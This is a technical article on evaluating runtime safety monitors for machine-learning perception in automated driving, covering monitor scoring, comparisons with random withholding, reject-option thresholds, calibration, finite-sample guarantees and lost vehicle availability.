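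Withholding 41% of the images lowered the error rate among released outputs from 20.2% to 17.7%. The monitors removed 48% of the errors, but random withholding at the same rate would have removed 41%, so their ability to pick out bad images accounts for only about 7 percentage points of the reduction.

The next table shows the same calculation for every combination. "Box" is the box-abstraction monitor, which checks the detector's logits. The first three columns of numbers are the published scores, and the rest are calculated from them.

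| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Images withheld | Errors removed | Error per released output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 20.5% | 22.8% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.1% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Box | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 10.6% | 19.8% | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 34.9% | 36.6% | 19.5% |
| ODD + box | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 27.7% | 36.6% | 17.6% |
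| OOD + box | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 27.3% | 35.1% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 40.8% | 48.0% | 17.7% |

The three monitors have similar safety gains on their own, but only the box monitor is clearly better than chance. It removed about 88 errors, while random withholding at the same rate would have removed about 47. The ODD monitor removed 102, compared with 92 for random withholding. Chance alone would often shift the number removed by eight in either direction, and probably by more here, because there are about 28 similar images of each runway. The OOD monitor removed 91, compared with 85 for random withholding. There is therefore little evidence that either the ODD or the OOD monitor, which both check the input, identifies the detector's errors on ordinary images.

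Adding the OOD monitor to the other two very slightly raises the error per released output. The monitor withholds outputs for another 13.1% of the images, and 17.6% of those outputs are wrong, about the same proportion as among the outputs the system was already releasing. Error per input falls from 12.7% to 10.5%, but only because the system releases fewer outputs.

A combined safety gain close to the sum of the individual gains is weak evidence that the monitors are any good, because random monitors can produce one too. Dario and colleagues note that their combined gain nearly matches the sum, and take this as a sign that the monitors complement each other. The combined gain is about 76% of the sum, whereas three independent random monitors with the same withholding rates would reach about 85%, since they would rarely withhold the same images.

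The experiment is still useful as a demonstration, and Dario and colleagues deliberately kept the OOD monitor simple. They conclude that the monitors leave too little availability for safety-critical use. The error rate is equally a problem, since the model was wrong on more than one in six released images even with all three monitors running.

### When the images are corrupted

The OOD monitor is easier to justify on abnormal images, which are rare in the ordinary test set. Dario and colleagues altered all 2,212 images with extra brightness, two kinds of blur, fog and Gaussian noise (random changes to each pixel), at three strengths each. They left the aircraft's recorded position and attitude unchanged, so the ODD monitor could not react. The detector's error rate rose in all 15 cases, to between 24.2% for mild fog and 81.6% for strong noise.

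Under mild Gaussian noise, the OOD monitor had a residual hazard of zero, but it withheld 99.8% of the images (a safety gain of 0.319 plus an availability cost of 0.679). The detector was still right on 68.1% of all the images, and the monitor withheld nearly all of the ones it got right. The residual hazard was also zero in five other cases, and each time the monitor had withheld every image.

In the remaining nine cases, the OOD monitor released some images, so these cases show how well it picks out errors. In six of them, it removed a smaller share of the errors than of the images, so withholding images at random at the same rate would have done at least as well. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The following table gives examples, including one for the box monitor.

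| Corruption | Monitor | Images withheld | Errors removed | Error without monitor | Error per released output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, mild | OOD | 81.0% | 84.7% | 28.1% | 22.6% |
| Defocus blur, mild | OOD | 34.0% | 29.7% | 24.6% | 26.2% |
| Frosted blur, medium | OOD | 19.4% | 15.5% | 38.6% | 40.6% |
| Gaussian noise, medium | Box | 18.3% | 6.2% | 60.0% | 68.9% |

The last row is the most worrying. Medium noise made the detector wrong on 60% of the images. Most of the outputs the box monitor withheld were correct, so the error rate among released outputs rose to 68.9%.

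Under medium noise, the OOD monitor withheld every output, which is sensible when most outputs are wrong. It is more useful for detecting bad conditions than for sorting individual images, and this is the best argument for keeping an input check in front of the box monitor.

The OOD monitor's availability cost was 15.0% on ordinary images and 67.9% under mild noise, so its overall availability cost depends on how common mild noise is. If one image in a hundred has mild noise, it is about 15.5%, and if half of them do, it is about 41.5%. A published availability cost therefore applies only to a vehicle that sees roughly the same mix of conditions as the test set.

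### Finding errors or finding unusual inputs

The three scores also depend on what the monitor is supposed to find. Guerin and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a small network that classified 79% of the normal test images correctly. They created unusual inputs by changing the brightness of all 10,000 test images.

The comparison used two monitors that differed only in the source of their features, the numbers they use to describe an image. One took its features from inside the classifier, and the other from a separate autoencoder. Each monitor learned what normal features look like for each class, with a threshold strict enough to discard 30% of the training images.

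The table below shows how well the monitors found the classifier's errors, as scored by Guerin and colleagues. The last three columns are again derived from the published scores.

| Source of features | SG | RH | AC | Images withheld | Errors removed | Error per released output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.184 | 0.140 | 0.304 | 48.8% | 56.8% | 27.3% |
| Classifier | 0.074 | 0.251 | 0.154 | 22.8% | 22.8% | 32.5% |

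By this measure, neither monitor is the obvious choice. The autoencoder monitor removes more errors but has about twice the availability cost, so a designer who can't give up much availability might prefer the classifier monitor. When the same monitors were scored on finding the images with altered brightness, the autoencoder monitor had a much higher safety gain and looked like the better choice.

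The monitors had not changed, but some of their decisions counted differently. Withholding the output for an altered image that the classifier still gets right counts as lost availability if the aim is to find errors, but as a safety gain if the aim is to find altered images. The reverse is true of a normal image that the classifier gets wrong, so scoring on altered images gives no credit for withholding that output, even though it could cause an accident.

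The classifier monitor removed 22.8% of the errors by withholding 22.8% of the images, which is no better than withholding images at random. It reduced availability less than the autoencoder monitor only because it withheld fewer images. The autoencoder monitor did better than chance, but the test set favored it, since many of the errors came from the brightness changes that its features respond to.

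Guérin and colleagues saw the same thing when they compared six monitors. The benefit of ReAct, a method that clips unusually high values inside the network, was clearest when they scored monitors on finding errors.

### A fuzzy monitor for driving perception

Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, used the three scores to test a monitor whose rules people can read. The monitor uses the weather, the type of road, the time of day and image qualities such as brightness, contrast and blur, but no information from inside the detector. It learns groups of similar conditions from driving images, and whether the detector tends to miss objects in each group. The rules are "fuzzy" because an image can belong to a group to varying degrees.

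The monitor learned ten groups from 6,127 images and marked two of them as unreliable. One was a dark city street at night in clear weather. Salvi and colleagues excluded these two groups from the operational design domain, which left 87% of the 2,626 validation images. They then compared the fuzzy monitor with three other classifiers and a random monitor, first on images where the detector had missed any object:

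| Monitor | SG | RH | AC | SG + RH | Images withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.202 | 0.194 | 0.236 | 0.396 | 43.8% |
| Naive Bayes | 0.185 | 0.290 | 0.208 | 0.475 | 39.3% |
| Decision tree | 0.193 | 0.221 | 0.206 | 0.414 | 40.0% |
| Neural network | 0.033 | 0.442 | 0.050 | 0.475 | 8.2% |
| Fuzzy | 0.0175 | 0.397 | 0.0145 | 0.414 | 3.2% |

The fuzzy monitor reduced availability by far the least, mainly because it withheld only 3.2% of the images. This removed 4.2% of the errors, and the error rate among released outputs fell only from 41.4% to 41.0%.

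A more basic problem is that the table's figures are inconsistent, so it is unsafe to rank the monitors from them. Safety gain and residual hazard add up to the detector's own error rate, so their sum should be the same in every row, but it ranges from 0.396 to 0.475. The random monitor withheld 43.8% of the images but removed 51% of the errors, a gap that chance would almost never produce with more than 2,000 images. Taken at face value, it also had the lowest error per released output of all five monitors, at 34.5%.

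Salvi and colleagues also scored the monitors on hazardous misses only, those in the region directly ahead of the car. Here the fuzzy monitor had a safety gain of zero, a residual hazard of about 0.005 and an availability cost of 0.032. The neural network removed most of the hazardous misses but withheld 77% of the images to do so.

They argue that the fuzzy monitor had little hazard left to remove because they had already excluded the worst conditions. This is reasonable for hazardous misses, which affected only about a dozen images. If there were 13 such images, a monitor that withheld 3.2% of images at random would catch none of them about two times in three. A safety gain of zero is therefore only weak evidence against the monitor, and no evidence for it. The argument does not work for misses in general, because the detector still missed something in about 40% of the images.

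The readable rules may be more useful than the monitor. Salvi and colleagues turned them into a written specification of where the detector may operate, and used the error rates of the remaining groups in a safety argument for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. A designer could do the same and use a different monitor at runtime.

### A checklist for reading a reported result

Most of these problems are easy to find with a few sums and some questions about the test:

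1. What counts as a wrong output? Look for the required overlap between boxes, how the study treats missed objects, and whether it gives serious errors more weight. A monitor scored on finding unusual inputs still needs a separate test on errors.

2. Do safety gain and residual hazard add up to the same total for every monitor? Differences of 0.001 are rounding. Larger ones suggest that the monitors saw different images, or that the scores contain a mistake.

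3. How many outputs did the monitor withhold? Add safety gain and availability cost. If the answer is close to 100%, a residual hazard of zero means very little.

4. Would random withholding have done as well? Compare the share of errors removed with the share of outputs withheld. This is a real possibility even for published methods. Ferreira, Arlat and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, found that three monitors were no more accurate than a random one across 79 benchmark datasets.

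5. What is the error per released output? Divide residual hazard by one minus the share withheld, and compare the result with the model's error rate without the monitor.

6. How many errors does the comparison include? Convert the proportions back into numbers of images. Several thousand images may contain only a dozen dangerous errors, and many images of the same place provide less evidence than their number suggests.

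7. Who chose the threshold, and with what data? For five of their six monitors, Guérin and colleagues used the threshold with the best F1 score, which balances the share of errors caught against the share of alarms that are right. That is fair for comparing methods, but a designer has to fix the threshold before the vehicle goes into service. The difference can be large. In *RESCUE* (2026), a test of monitors for robots, one monitor had a threshold meant to give 5% false alarms, but its actual rate was 26.5%.

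8. Did the test conditions occur in realistic proportions? If the study reports ordinary and abnormal images separately, weight the scores by how often the vehicle will meet each kind.

9. Did the alarm come early enough to help? Scores for single images cannot answer this. In *RESCUE*, every real monitor raised its alarm too late for recovery in more than half of the relevant runs when the robot carried on after the alarm. Ferreira and colleagues describe a more direct test, in which engineers replay the same scenarios with and without the monitor and measure the safety gained and the availability lost by the whole system.

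## Setting the threshold for withholding

A monitor's score only ranks outputs from more to less trustworthy, so the designer still has to choose the threshold for withholding an output. A labelled test set shows how each threshold would affect availability and reliability.

### The error–coverage curve

To draw the curve, engineers sort the test outputs from the highest score to the lowest. They calculate the error per released output if the system released only the first output, then the first two, and so on, and plot it against the coverage. Each point on the curve corresponds to one threshold.

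Suppose a test set has ten outputs, and the fourth, eighth and tenth in the ranking are wrong. Some points on the curve are:

| Outputs released | Coverage | Error, this ranking | Error, perfect ranking | Error, random ranking (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 8 | 80% | 25% | 12.5% | 30% |
| 7 | 70% | 14% | 0% | 30% |
| 4 | 40% | 25% | 0% | 30% |
| 3 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 30% |

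A perfect ranking puts every correct output ahead of every wrong one. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) gives a formula for the resulting error rate. For a model with accuracy a, the error rate among released outputs at coverage c is 0 when c is at most a, and 1 − a/c when c is larger. A random ranking gives the model's overall error rate at every coverage.

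On a real curve, the error rate can rise as the system withholds more outputs. Reducing the released outputs from seven to four removes three correct outputs and no errors, so the error rate rises from 14% to 25%. Testing on thousands of outputs makes the curve smoother, but the low-coverage end stays jagged because few outputs are released there.

In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) measured six points on the curve of a network that classified 93.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. They ranked its outputs by the top softmax score, set each threshold aiming for a different maximum error, and tested the results on about 5,000 pictures. The last two columns below, calculated from their figures, compare each row with the one above it.

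| Maximum error | Coverage | Error per released output | Share of newly withheld outputs that were wrong | Correct outputs lost per error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 97.8% | 5.7% | – | – |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.9% | 50% | 1.0 |
| 4% | 93.2% | 3.8% | 40% | 1.5 |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.6% | 34% | 1.9 |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.5% | 22% | 3.6 |
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.9% | 9% | 10 |

The number of outputs withheld per error removed rises tenfold down the table, though the figure for the last step is rough because that step removes only about 27 errors. C. K. Chow described the general relation in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose that outputs at the threshold have a probability t of being wrong, and that t falls as the threshold becomes stricter. Withholding another 1% of the inputs then lowers the error rate, measured over all inputs, by t × 1%. This reduction is half a percentage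 point when t is 0.5, but only a hundredth of a point when t is 0.01, where 99 out of every 100 additional outputs withheld are correct.

### Chow's rule

Chow also worked out where to stop. Let p be the probability that the model's best answer is right. Say that a correct released output costs nothing, a wrong one costs C_e, and a withheld one costs C_r. The average cost of releasing the output is (1 − p) × C_e, and the cost of withholding it is C_r. Withholding is cheaper when (1 − p) × C_e is greater than C_r, which is the same as:

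p < 1 − C_r / C_e

If an error is 1,000 times as harmful as a withheld output, the threshold is 1 − 1/1,000, or 0.999. One in 1,000 outputs at that threshold is wrong, so the designer is willing to withhold 999 correct outputs to stop one error. If an error is only 10 times as harmful, the threshold is 0.9.

With two labels, a random guess is right half the time, so its penalty is, on average, half that of an error. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of the field, therefore notes that the penalty for withholding an output should be less than half the penalty for an error. Otherwise, the system would do better to guess.

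The cost of withholding an output depends on the situation, because it includes whatever the vehicle does without the output and any danger in doing it. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of Chow's rule in which this cost varies between inputs. If an error has a cost of 1,000, and withholding has a cost of 1 in slow traffic and 20 on a motorway, the threshold is 0.999 in slow traffic and 0.98 on the motorway. Errors probably also have a higher cost at high speed, which would raise the motorway threshold.

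Different errors can also have different costs. Take a driverless train that labels the track "clear" or "obstacle", and suppose that missing an obstacle costs 1,000, braking for nothing costs 5 and withholding the label costs 1. If q is the probability of an obstacle, the three choices cost:

- 1,000 × q for releasing "clear"
- 5 × (1 − q) for releasing "obstacle"
- 1 for withholding

To minimize expected loss, the system should output "clear" when q is below 0.001, output "obstacle" when q is above 0.8, and withhold its output in between. A single threshold on the top score can't implement this rule, because "clear" requires 99.9% confidence and "obstacle" requires only 80%.

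### What miscalibrated probabilities do to the rule

Chow's rule assumes that p is the real probability of being right, while a network supplies only a score. A score is calibrated if, for example, outputs that score 0.8 are right 80% of the time. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, calculated what it costs to act on scores that are not calibrated. For a choice between releasing and withholding, their formula gives an average loss per output of:

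- C_e × (distance between the real probability and the threshold), if the score and the real probability are on opposite sides of the threshold
- 0, if they are on the same side

Suppose a network gives a score of 0.9995 to outputs that are right 99% of the time. If releasing a wrong output has a loss of 1,000 and withholding an output has a loss of 1, the system releases these outputs because their score is above the threshold of 0.999. The average loss for each is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, which is 9 more than if the system had withheld it. If the network also gives a score of 0.98 to outputs that are right 95% of the time, the error adds no loss, because the system would withhold them at either value. Miscalibration therefore matters only near the threshold, and a high ratio of losses puts the threshold where networks tend to be overconfident.

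The designer can correct the scores or move the threshold. Perez-Lebel and colleagues show that the two remedies are equally good as long as a higher score always means a higher real probability. Neither helps if outputs with the same score have different chances of being right. Suppose half of the outputs with a certain score come from daytime images and are right 99.99% of the time, while the other half come from night images and are right 99.83% of the time. The average is 99.91%, so a perfectly calibrated system releases them all, including the night ones that it should withhold. The monitor needs more information than the score to separate the two groups.

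Calibration is also difficult to check at such high values. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1 in 1,000 outputs near the threshold are wrong, an engineer would need to examine about 3,000 of them and find no errors.

For these reasons, the reject-option survey advises choosing thresholds from measured error rates rather than applying Chow's rule to estimated scores. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that Chow's rule is not optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Setting these thresholds takes more data because engineers need enough examples of every class.

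The simplest alternative is to add up the losses at each threshold on labelled data. In the CIFAR-10 example, suppose each released error has a loss of 10 and each withheld output a loss of 1. For every 10,000 inputs, the 2% row has about 126 released errors and 1,534 withheld outputs, so its total loss is about 2,800. This is the lowest of the six rows, with the 1% row at about 2,860 and the 3% row at about 3,370. The calculation uses the scores only to rank the outputs, so the scores don't need to be calibrated.

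### Three ways to pose the choice

Many designers would struggle to assign a numerical penalty to a withheld output. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of setting penalties for disengaging an autopilot. They instead set a limit on the error and look for the highest coverage that stays within it. A third option is to limit how often the system withholds an output and then minimize the error.

| What the designer fixes | What the designer optimises | When it suits | If inputs become harder |
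|---|---|---|---|
| The cost of an error and of a withheld output | Total cost | Both costs are known | The system withholds more |
| Maximum error per released output | Coverage | A safety case states an error rate | The threshold has to become stricter |
| Maximum share withheld | Error per released output | People or machines can process only so many withheld inputs | The system releases more errors |

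*Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) gives the usual reason for limiting the share of outputs withheld, which is that nobody can quantify how bad it is to withhold an output, but only a limited number of withheld outputs can be handled. A control room that assists a fleet of shuttles, for example, can answer only a certain number of calls an hour. It is dangerous for the software to enforce this limit by loosening the threshold, because in fog the system would release doubtful outputs to stay within the limit. It is safer to keep the threshold and run fewer shuttles.

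In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) proved that all three formulations lead to the same kind of solution, in which the system ranks outputs by their expected error and releases those below a cut-off. The formulations differ only in how they determine the cut-off. For outputs exactly at the cut-off, the optimal strategy may have to choose at random. For example, if 5% of all outputs share one score, no cut-off can release only half of them. A designer who does not want random choices in a safety function can withhold the whole group and accept slightly lower coverage.

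This means that a team can build and test its monitor before anyone has agreed on costs or limits, and that a limit on error corresponds to a cost ratio. Franc and Prusa give an explicit relation between the two in *On Discriminative Learning of Prediction Uncertainty*. In the CIFAR-10 example, a maximum error of 2% and a cost ratio of 10 select the same row of the table. Any ratio between about 5 and 11 selects that row, because the step into it removes one error for every 4.6 outputs withheld, and the next step removes one for every 11.3.

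The formulations can be combined. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) describes a method that limits the error among released outputs and also scores each setting by the value of what it releases minus a fixed penalty for everything it withholds. *MOBA* (2019) points out that, in two-class problems, limiting the share of outputs withheld still requires specifying how serious one kind of mistake is relative to the other, such as missing an obstacle versus braking unnecessarily.

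### Guarantees from a limited number of images

A threshold can meet its target on the test images by luck. Finite-sample guarantees account for this and require no assumptions about the shape of the data distribution or the quality of the model.

Suppose a designer wants at most 1% of released outputs to be wrong and has set aside 2,500 labelled images. One threshold releases 2,000 of them, of which 10 are wrong. The measured error is 0.5%, but the true rate may be higher. Geifman and El-Yaniv look for the error rate b at which a result this good would be a rare fluke, with a small probability δ:

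sum over j from 0 to 10 of C(2000, j) × b^j × (1 − b)^(2000 − j) = δ

Here C(2000, j) is the number of ways to choose j outputs from 2,000, and the sum is the probability of ten or fewer errors. For δ = 5%, b is about 0.85%.

This would be enough if the designer had tested only one threshold. Testing several and keeping the best makes it more likely that the chosen threshold's measured error is low by chance. Geifman and El-Yaniv's method halves the range of candidates at each step, so with 2,500 images it tests 12 thresholds, and it divides δ by 12 to compensate. The bound then rises to about 1.08%, so the designer can't promise 1%, even though the measured error is only 0.5%. With 10,000 labelled images and the same proportions, the bound would be about 0.75%.

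The CIFAR-10 experiment used a much stricter δ of 0.1%, and the error on new images stayed below the bound for all six thresholds. The guarantee requires the images to be independent and to come from the same source as those in service, so it does not cover consecutive video frames, which are far from independent.

Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction from sets of labels to other kinds of loss. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least strict setting that meets a slightly tightened limit. For error per input, with n labelled images and a limit α, the condition is:

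(wrong outputs released + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next image as an error. With 2,500 images and a limit of 1%, the threshold may release up to 24 errors, since (24 + 1)/(2,500 + 1) is just under 1%.

This method needs slightly weaker assumptions about the data. The images, including the new one, must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. The loss must also have a maximum and never increase as the threshold becomes stricter. Error per input satisfies both conditions.

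The guarantee holds only on average over the calibration sets that the designer might have collected. In a test on medical images with a limit of 10%, Angelopoulos and colleagues repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average loss was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits must have exceeded 10%. A manufacturer usually calibrates once and installs the same threshold in every vehicle. If that calibration set produces a threshold that allows too many errors, the whole fleet is affected. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound suits this situation better because it limits the chance of this happening.

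Standard conformal risk control doesn't guarantee the error rate among released outputs, because that rate can rise as the threshold becomes stricter. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, shows that the guarantee can be restored if adding or removing one calibration example barely changes the result. The designer estimates that change and tightens the error limit by the same amount. In a test with 1,000 calibration images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the target was 90% accuracy among released outputs, and the estimated correction was 0.6 percentage points. Accuracy was just below 90% without the correction and slightly above with it. A method with a high-probability guarantee was much more conservative.

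A correction of that size is minor when the limit is 10%, but it exceeds a limit of 0.5%. Angelopoulos also estimates the correction by resampling the calibration images, and no one has yet proved that this estimate is reliable. The older binomial bound is easier to defend for a strict safety limit.

Any such guarantee needs a lot of data when errors have to be rare. *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers* (Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues, 2023) uses a related method and gives a sufficient sample size of (7.47/ε) × ln(1/δ), where ε is the highest acceptable probability that an input is unsafe but treated as safe. For ε = 0.1% and δ = 5%, this is about 22,400 labelled examples, and official hazard targets are far stricter than 0.1%.

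### Why real curves fall short of the ideal

A guarantee can be valid and still leave a system with very low coverage, because it takes the ranking as it is. In the CIFAR-10 example, a perfect ranking would have released no errors at 93.2% coverage, while the real one had an error of 3.8%. Rabanser and Papernot call this difference the selective classification gap and derive an upper limit for it, which is the sum of five terms:

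- Irreducible noise. Some images do not contain the answer, such as a distant shape in fog that could be a person or a post. Cleaner labels can remove the part of the noise that comes from labelling mistakes.
- Limits of the model. A small network gets some images wrong that a larger one would get right.
- Ranking errors. The monitor gives some wrong outputs higher scores than correct ones.
- Limited data. A small test set gives an inexact threshold and an inexact curve.
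- Imperfect training and distribution shift, meaning that images in service differ from those in training.

Because of the noise, no monitor can be expected to reach the perfect curve. Suppose every output of a model has exactly a 90% chance of being right. The perfect curve shows zero error at 90% coverage, but no output is more likely to be wrong than any other, so even the best possible monitor does no better than withholding outputs at random. The gap between a monitor's curve and the perfect curve is then a poor measure of the monitor's quality.

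Ranking errors are the part of the gap that a monitor's designer can most directly reduce. Corrections that keep the scores in the same order, including many calibration methods, don't change the curve. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are more than two labels. Rabanser and Papernot tested it on three networks of different sizes using CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. It consistently improved calibration but left the gap largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced the gap the most, because averaging the networks' answers reorders the outputs.

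Histogram binning, a popular correction, worsens the choice of which outputs to withhold. It sorts scores into a few groups and gives each group a single value. Outputs that originally had different scores become tied, so the choice within each group becomes random.

A designer could use the five terms to decide where to spend money. If a larger model and an ensemble both fail to improve the curve, the remaining errors may be due to noise, in which case a better camera would help more than a better monitor. The terms overlap, as Rabanser and Papernot acknowledge, because a larger model often ranks its outputs better too. They also count all errors as equally serious.

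### When conditions change

A fixed threshold can fail in two ways, sometimes both at once, when conditions change. If scores fall along with accuracy, the system withholds more outputs and becomes less available. If accuracy falls but scores stay high, the system keeps releasing outputs and more of them are wrong.

Suppose a threshold releases 90% of images in clear weather, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 50% of images in fog, with an error rate of 4%. If one image in ten is foggy, the overall error rate among released outputs is about 0.7%, which meets a limit of 1%. On a day of continuous fog, the error rate is 4%, four times the limit. The guarantee holds for the mixture of weather in the calibration images and doesn't apply to any particular day.

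Rabanser and Papernot measured this effect with artificially corrupted CIFAR-10 images and with tissue images from a hospital system that was not in the training data. The stronger the change, the further the curve fell below the ideal. A stricter threshold therefore only partly helps in bad conditions, because the ranking also gets worse.

Separate thresholds for clear weather, rain and fog are a better remedy if the vehicle can reliably detect which condition it is in. Each threshold needs its own calibration images, so the 2,500 images in the earlier example would become 7,500. If a condition has too few images to set a threshold, the designer can exclude it from the operational design domain.

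Rechecking a threshold in service is harder than setting it, because nobody labels the images as they arrive. Engineers can still do several things:

1. Track the share of outputs withheld. This needs no labels, and a jump from 5% to 9% is a clear sign that something has changed. A steady rate proves little, because the network may have become confidently wrong.

2. Label a random sample of released outputs and recalculate the bound. Four errors or fewer in 1,000 independent outputs support a limit of 1% at 95% confidence. Five errors do not.

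3. Label some withheld outputs too. If nearly all of them are correct, the threshold may be stricter than it needs to be.

4. Use answers that arrive later. A shape that was doubtful at 80 metres is often obvious at 20, so recordings can provide labels for some of the earlier images.

5. Set the threshold again after any change to the model or the camera. A retrained network can be more accurate and still have a completely different range of scores.

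The reject-option survey also describes thresholds that automatically loosen after correct outputs and tighten after wrong ones. They require almost immediate feedback on whether an output was right, which is seldom available in a vehicle. A long run of easy images would also leave the threshold loose when a difficult one arrives. A cautious compromise is to let the software tighten the threshold by itself but require an engineer's approval to loosen it.

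*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that an attacker can also deliberately manipulate a model's uncertainty to hide errors or deny service while the model's accuracy stays high, so an ordinary accuracy test would not detect the attack. Rabanser's defence includes auditing the calibration, which is another reason to compare scores with labelled samples throughout the vehicle's life.

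### Who bears the lost service

One objection to cost ratios is that they combine losses that fall on different people. A wrong output from a self-driving taxi may injure a pedestrian who never chose to use the service, while a withheld output delays the passengers and perhaps an ambulance behind them. A single ratio makes the decision look like one person weighing a risk to themselves.

Average coverage can also hide uneven service. Suppose a robotaxi's perception system has 95% coverage overall. That could mean 99% in well-lit districts and 79% in a poorly lit one that accounts for a fifth of the driving. People who live in the poorly lit district or travel at night would bear most of the lost service, and the cost ratio would not show this.

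A common argument is that any threshold implies a ratio between the harm of an error and the harm of withholding an output, even if the designer never writes it down. The share of outputs at the threshold that are wrong equals the harm of withholding an output divided by the harm of an error. If 9% of them are wrong, the designer is treating an error as about 11 times as bad as a withheld output. A company that chose this threshold while saying that an error was 1,000 times as bad would be contradicting itself. It should withhold more outputs until only 1 in 1,000 of those at the threshold is wrong.

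This is a good reason to calculate the implied ratio, but it answers only part of the objection. The ratio describes how the system trades errors against lost outputs overall, but does not show who suffers from either. It also varies with conditions. If the company sets the same limit on error everywhere, outputs at the threshold might be wrong 9% of the time in one district and 2% in another. The company would then be treating an error as 11 times as bad as a lost output in the first district and 50 times as bad in the second, probably without having decided to.

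Designers can address this by reporting the implied ratio, coverage and error separately for each district and time of day. If the differences are hard to justify, they can vary the penalty for withholding by situation or improve the model where coverage is lowest. Loosening the threshold in the dark district would restore service there but expose its pedestrians to more errors.

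## Working out how much service is lost

A monitor that wrongly withholds only a few outputs can keep a vehicle out of service for much of the day, because a single withheld output may stop the vehicle for minutes.

### A pedestrian-braking test

Guerin and colleagues measured this effect in CARLA, a driving simulator. A car drove along a city street until a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. An emergency braking system stopped the car whenever the pedestrian detector placed a box in a fixed zone ahead of it. The monitor could also stop the car if the image had too little contrast or if boxes in consecutive frames were inconsistent. The researchers ran the scene 53 times, for 220 frames each, nearly always with an injected image fault such as smoke, sun flare or missing blocks of pixels.

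They then calculated safety gain (SG), residual hazard (RH) and availability cost (AC) in two ways:

| Scored on | SG | RH | AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single frames | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| The car's behaviour | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor looks much better when judged frame by frame than when judged by its effect on the car's behaviour. It caught about three quarters of the detector's errors and wrongly rejected 6.5% of the frames. However, about eight of the 53 runs would have ended in an accident without the monitor, and it prevented only half of those accidents. It also kept the car from running for an average of 176 of the 220 frames in which it could have been running.

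The 0.80 figure is based on the assumption that any triggered stop is instant and ends the run. A car that stops for an alarm at frame 44 therefore loses all 176 remaining frames. If it could have driven on after 20 frames, it would have lost 9% of the run. An early alarm also loses more driving in a longer run. The figure suits a vehicle that cannot restart by itself and whose camera is usually faulty, but it is not a sound estimate for normal driving.

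The two methods also treat harmless errors differently. If the detector misses someone on the pavement and the monitor raises an alarm, the frame-by-frame method counts the alarm as a safety gain. In the simulation, the car would not have hit that person, so stopping only loses time.

### Later tests in simulation

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) tested a safety layer that uses a laser scanner to find obstacles missed by a learned driving system. They placed an obstacle beside the car's lane, where the car could safely pass it. As in the 2022 experiment, a full stop ended the run. Without the safety layer, the car finished all ten runs. With a layer that could only brake to a full stop, it finished one. A third version used the driving system's own lane detection to work out which lane the obstacle was in, and eased off the throttle if the obstacle was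 in the next lane. With this version, the car finished seven runs.

When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, the car hit it in all ten runs without the layer and in none with it.

*Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (Shu, Hong and Guo, 2026) tested a camera-only planner on 3,625 five-second scenes rebuilt from real drives. The score for each scene was the car's progress compared with the human driver's, or zero if the car caused a collision or left the road. Basic safeguards, such as holding a stationary car until the vehicle ahead had moved off, reduced the scenes with such an incident from 103 to 90, but the average score fell from 0.936 to 0.924. Avoiding 13 incidents should have raised the average by about 0.004, so lost progress lowered it by about 0.016, roughly four times as much.

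Shu and colleagues recovered the lost progress by adding rules for moving off again. One rule lets a stationary car creep forward by up to 3.5 metres if a second detector reports at least 8 metres of free road. In a later version of the system, this rule and another for cars already rolling slowly raised the average score from 0.934 to 0.953, with no additional incidents. They also halved the number of scenes in which the vehicle behind ran into the stationary car, although that vehicle could not react because the simulator replayed its recorded path.

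The basic safeguards' effect on the average score depended heavily on the scenes tested. On a separate set of 1,000 scenes, they raised it from 0.9205 to 0.9711. Five-second scenes also can't show how long a real stop would last.

In *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a monitor that triggered braking cut collisions from 63.9% to 23.7% of simulated runs. Every scenario in the test was dangerous, so the test doesn't show how often the car would brake unnecessarily on an ordinary journey.

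### Acting only after several rejections

If a vehicle's camera takes 10 images a second and the monitor wrongly withholds 3% of the outputs, there are 1,080 false rejections an hour. That is one every 3.3 seconds on average, so a car that stopped for each of them would hardly move.

Designers can make the vehicle respond only after several rejections in a row, say five. If the frames are independent, the expected number of false stops is:

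36,000 frames an hour × 0.03⁵ = 0.00087 an hour

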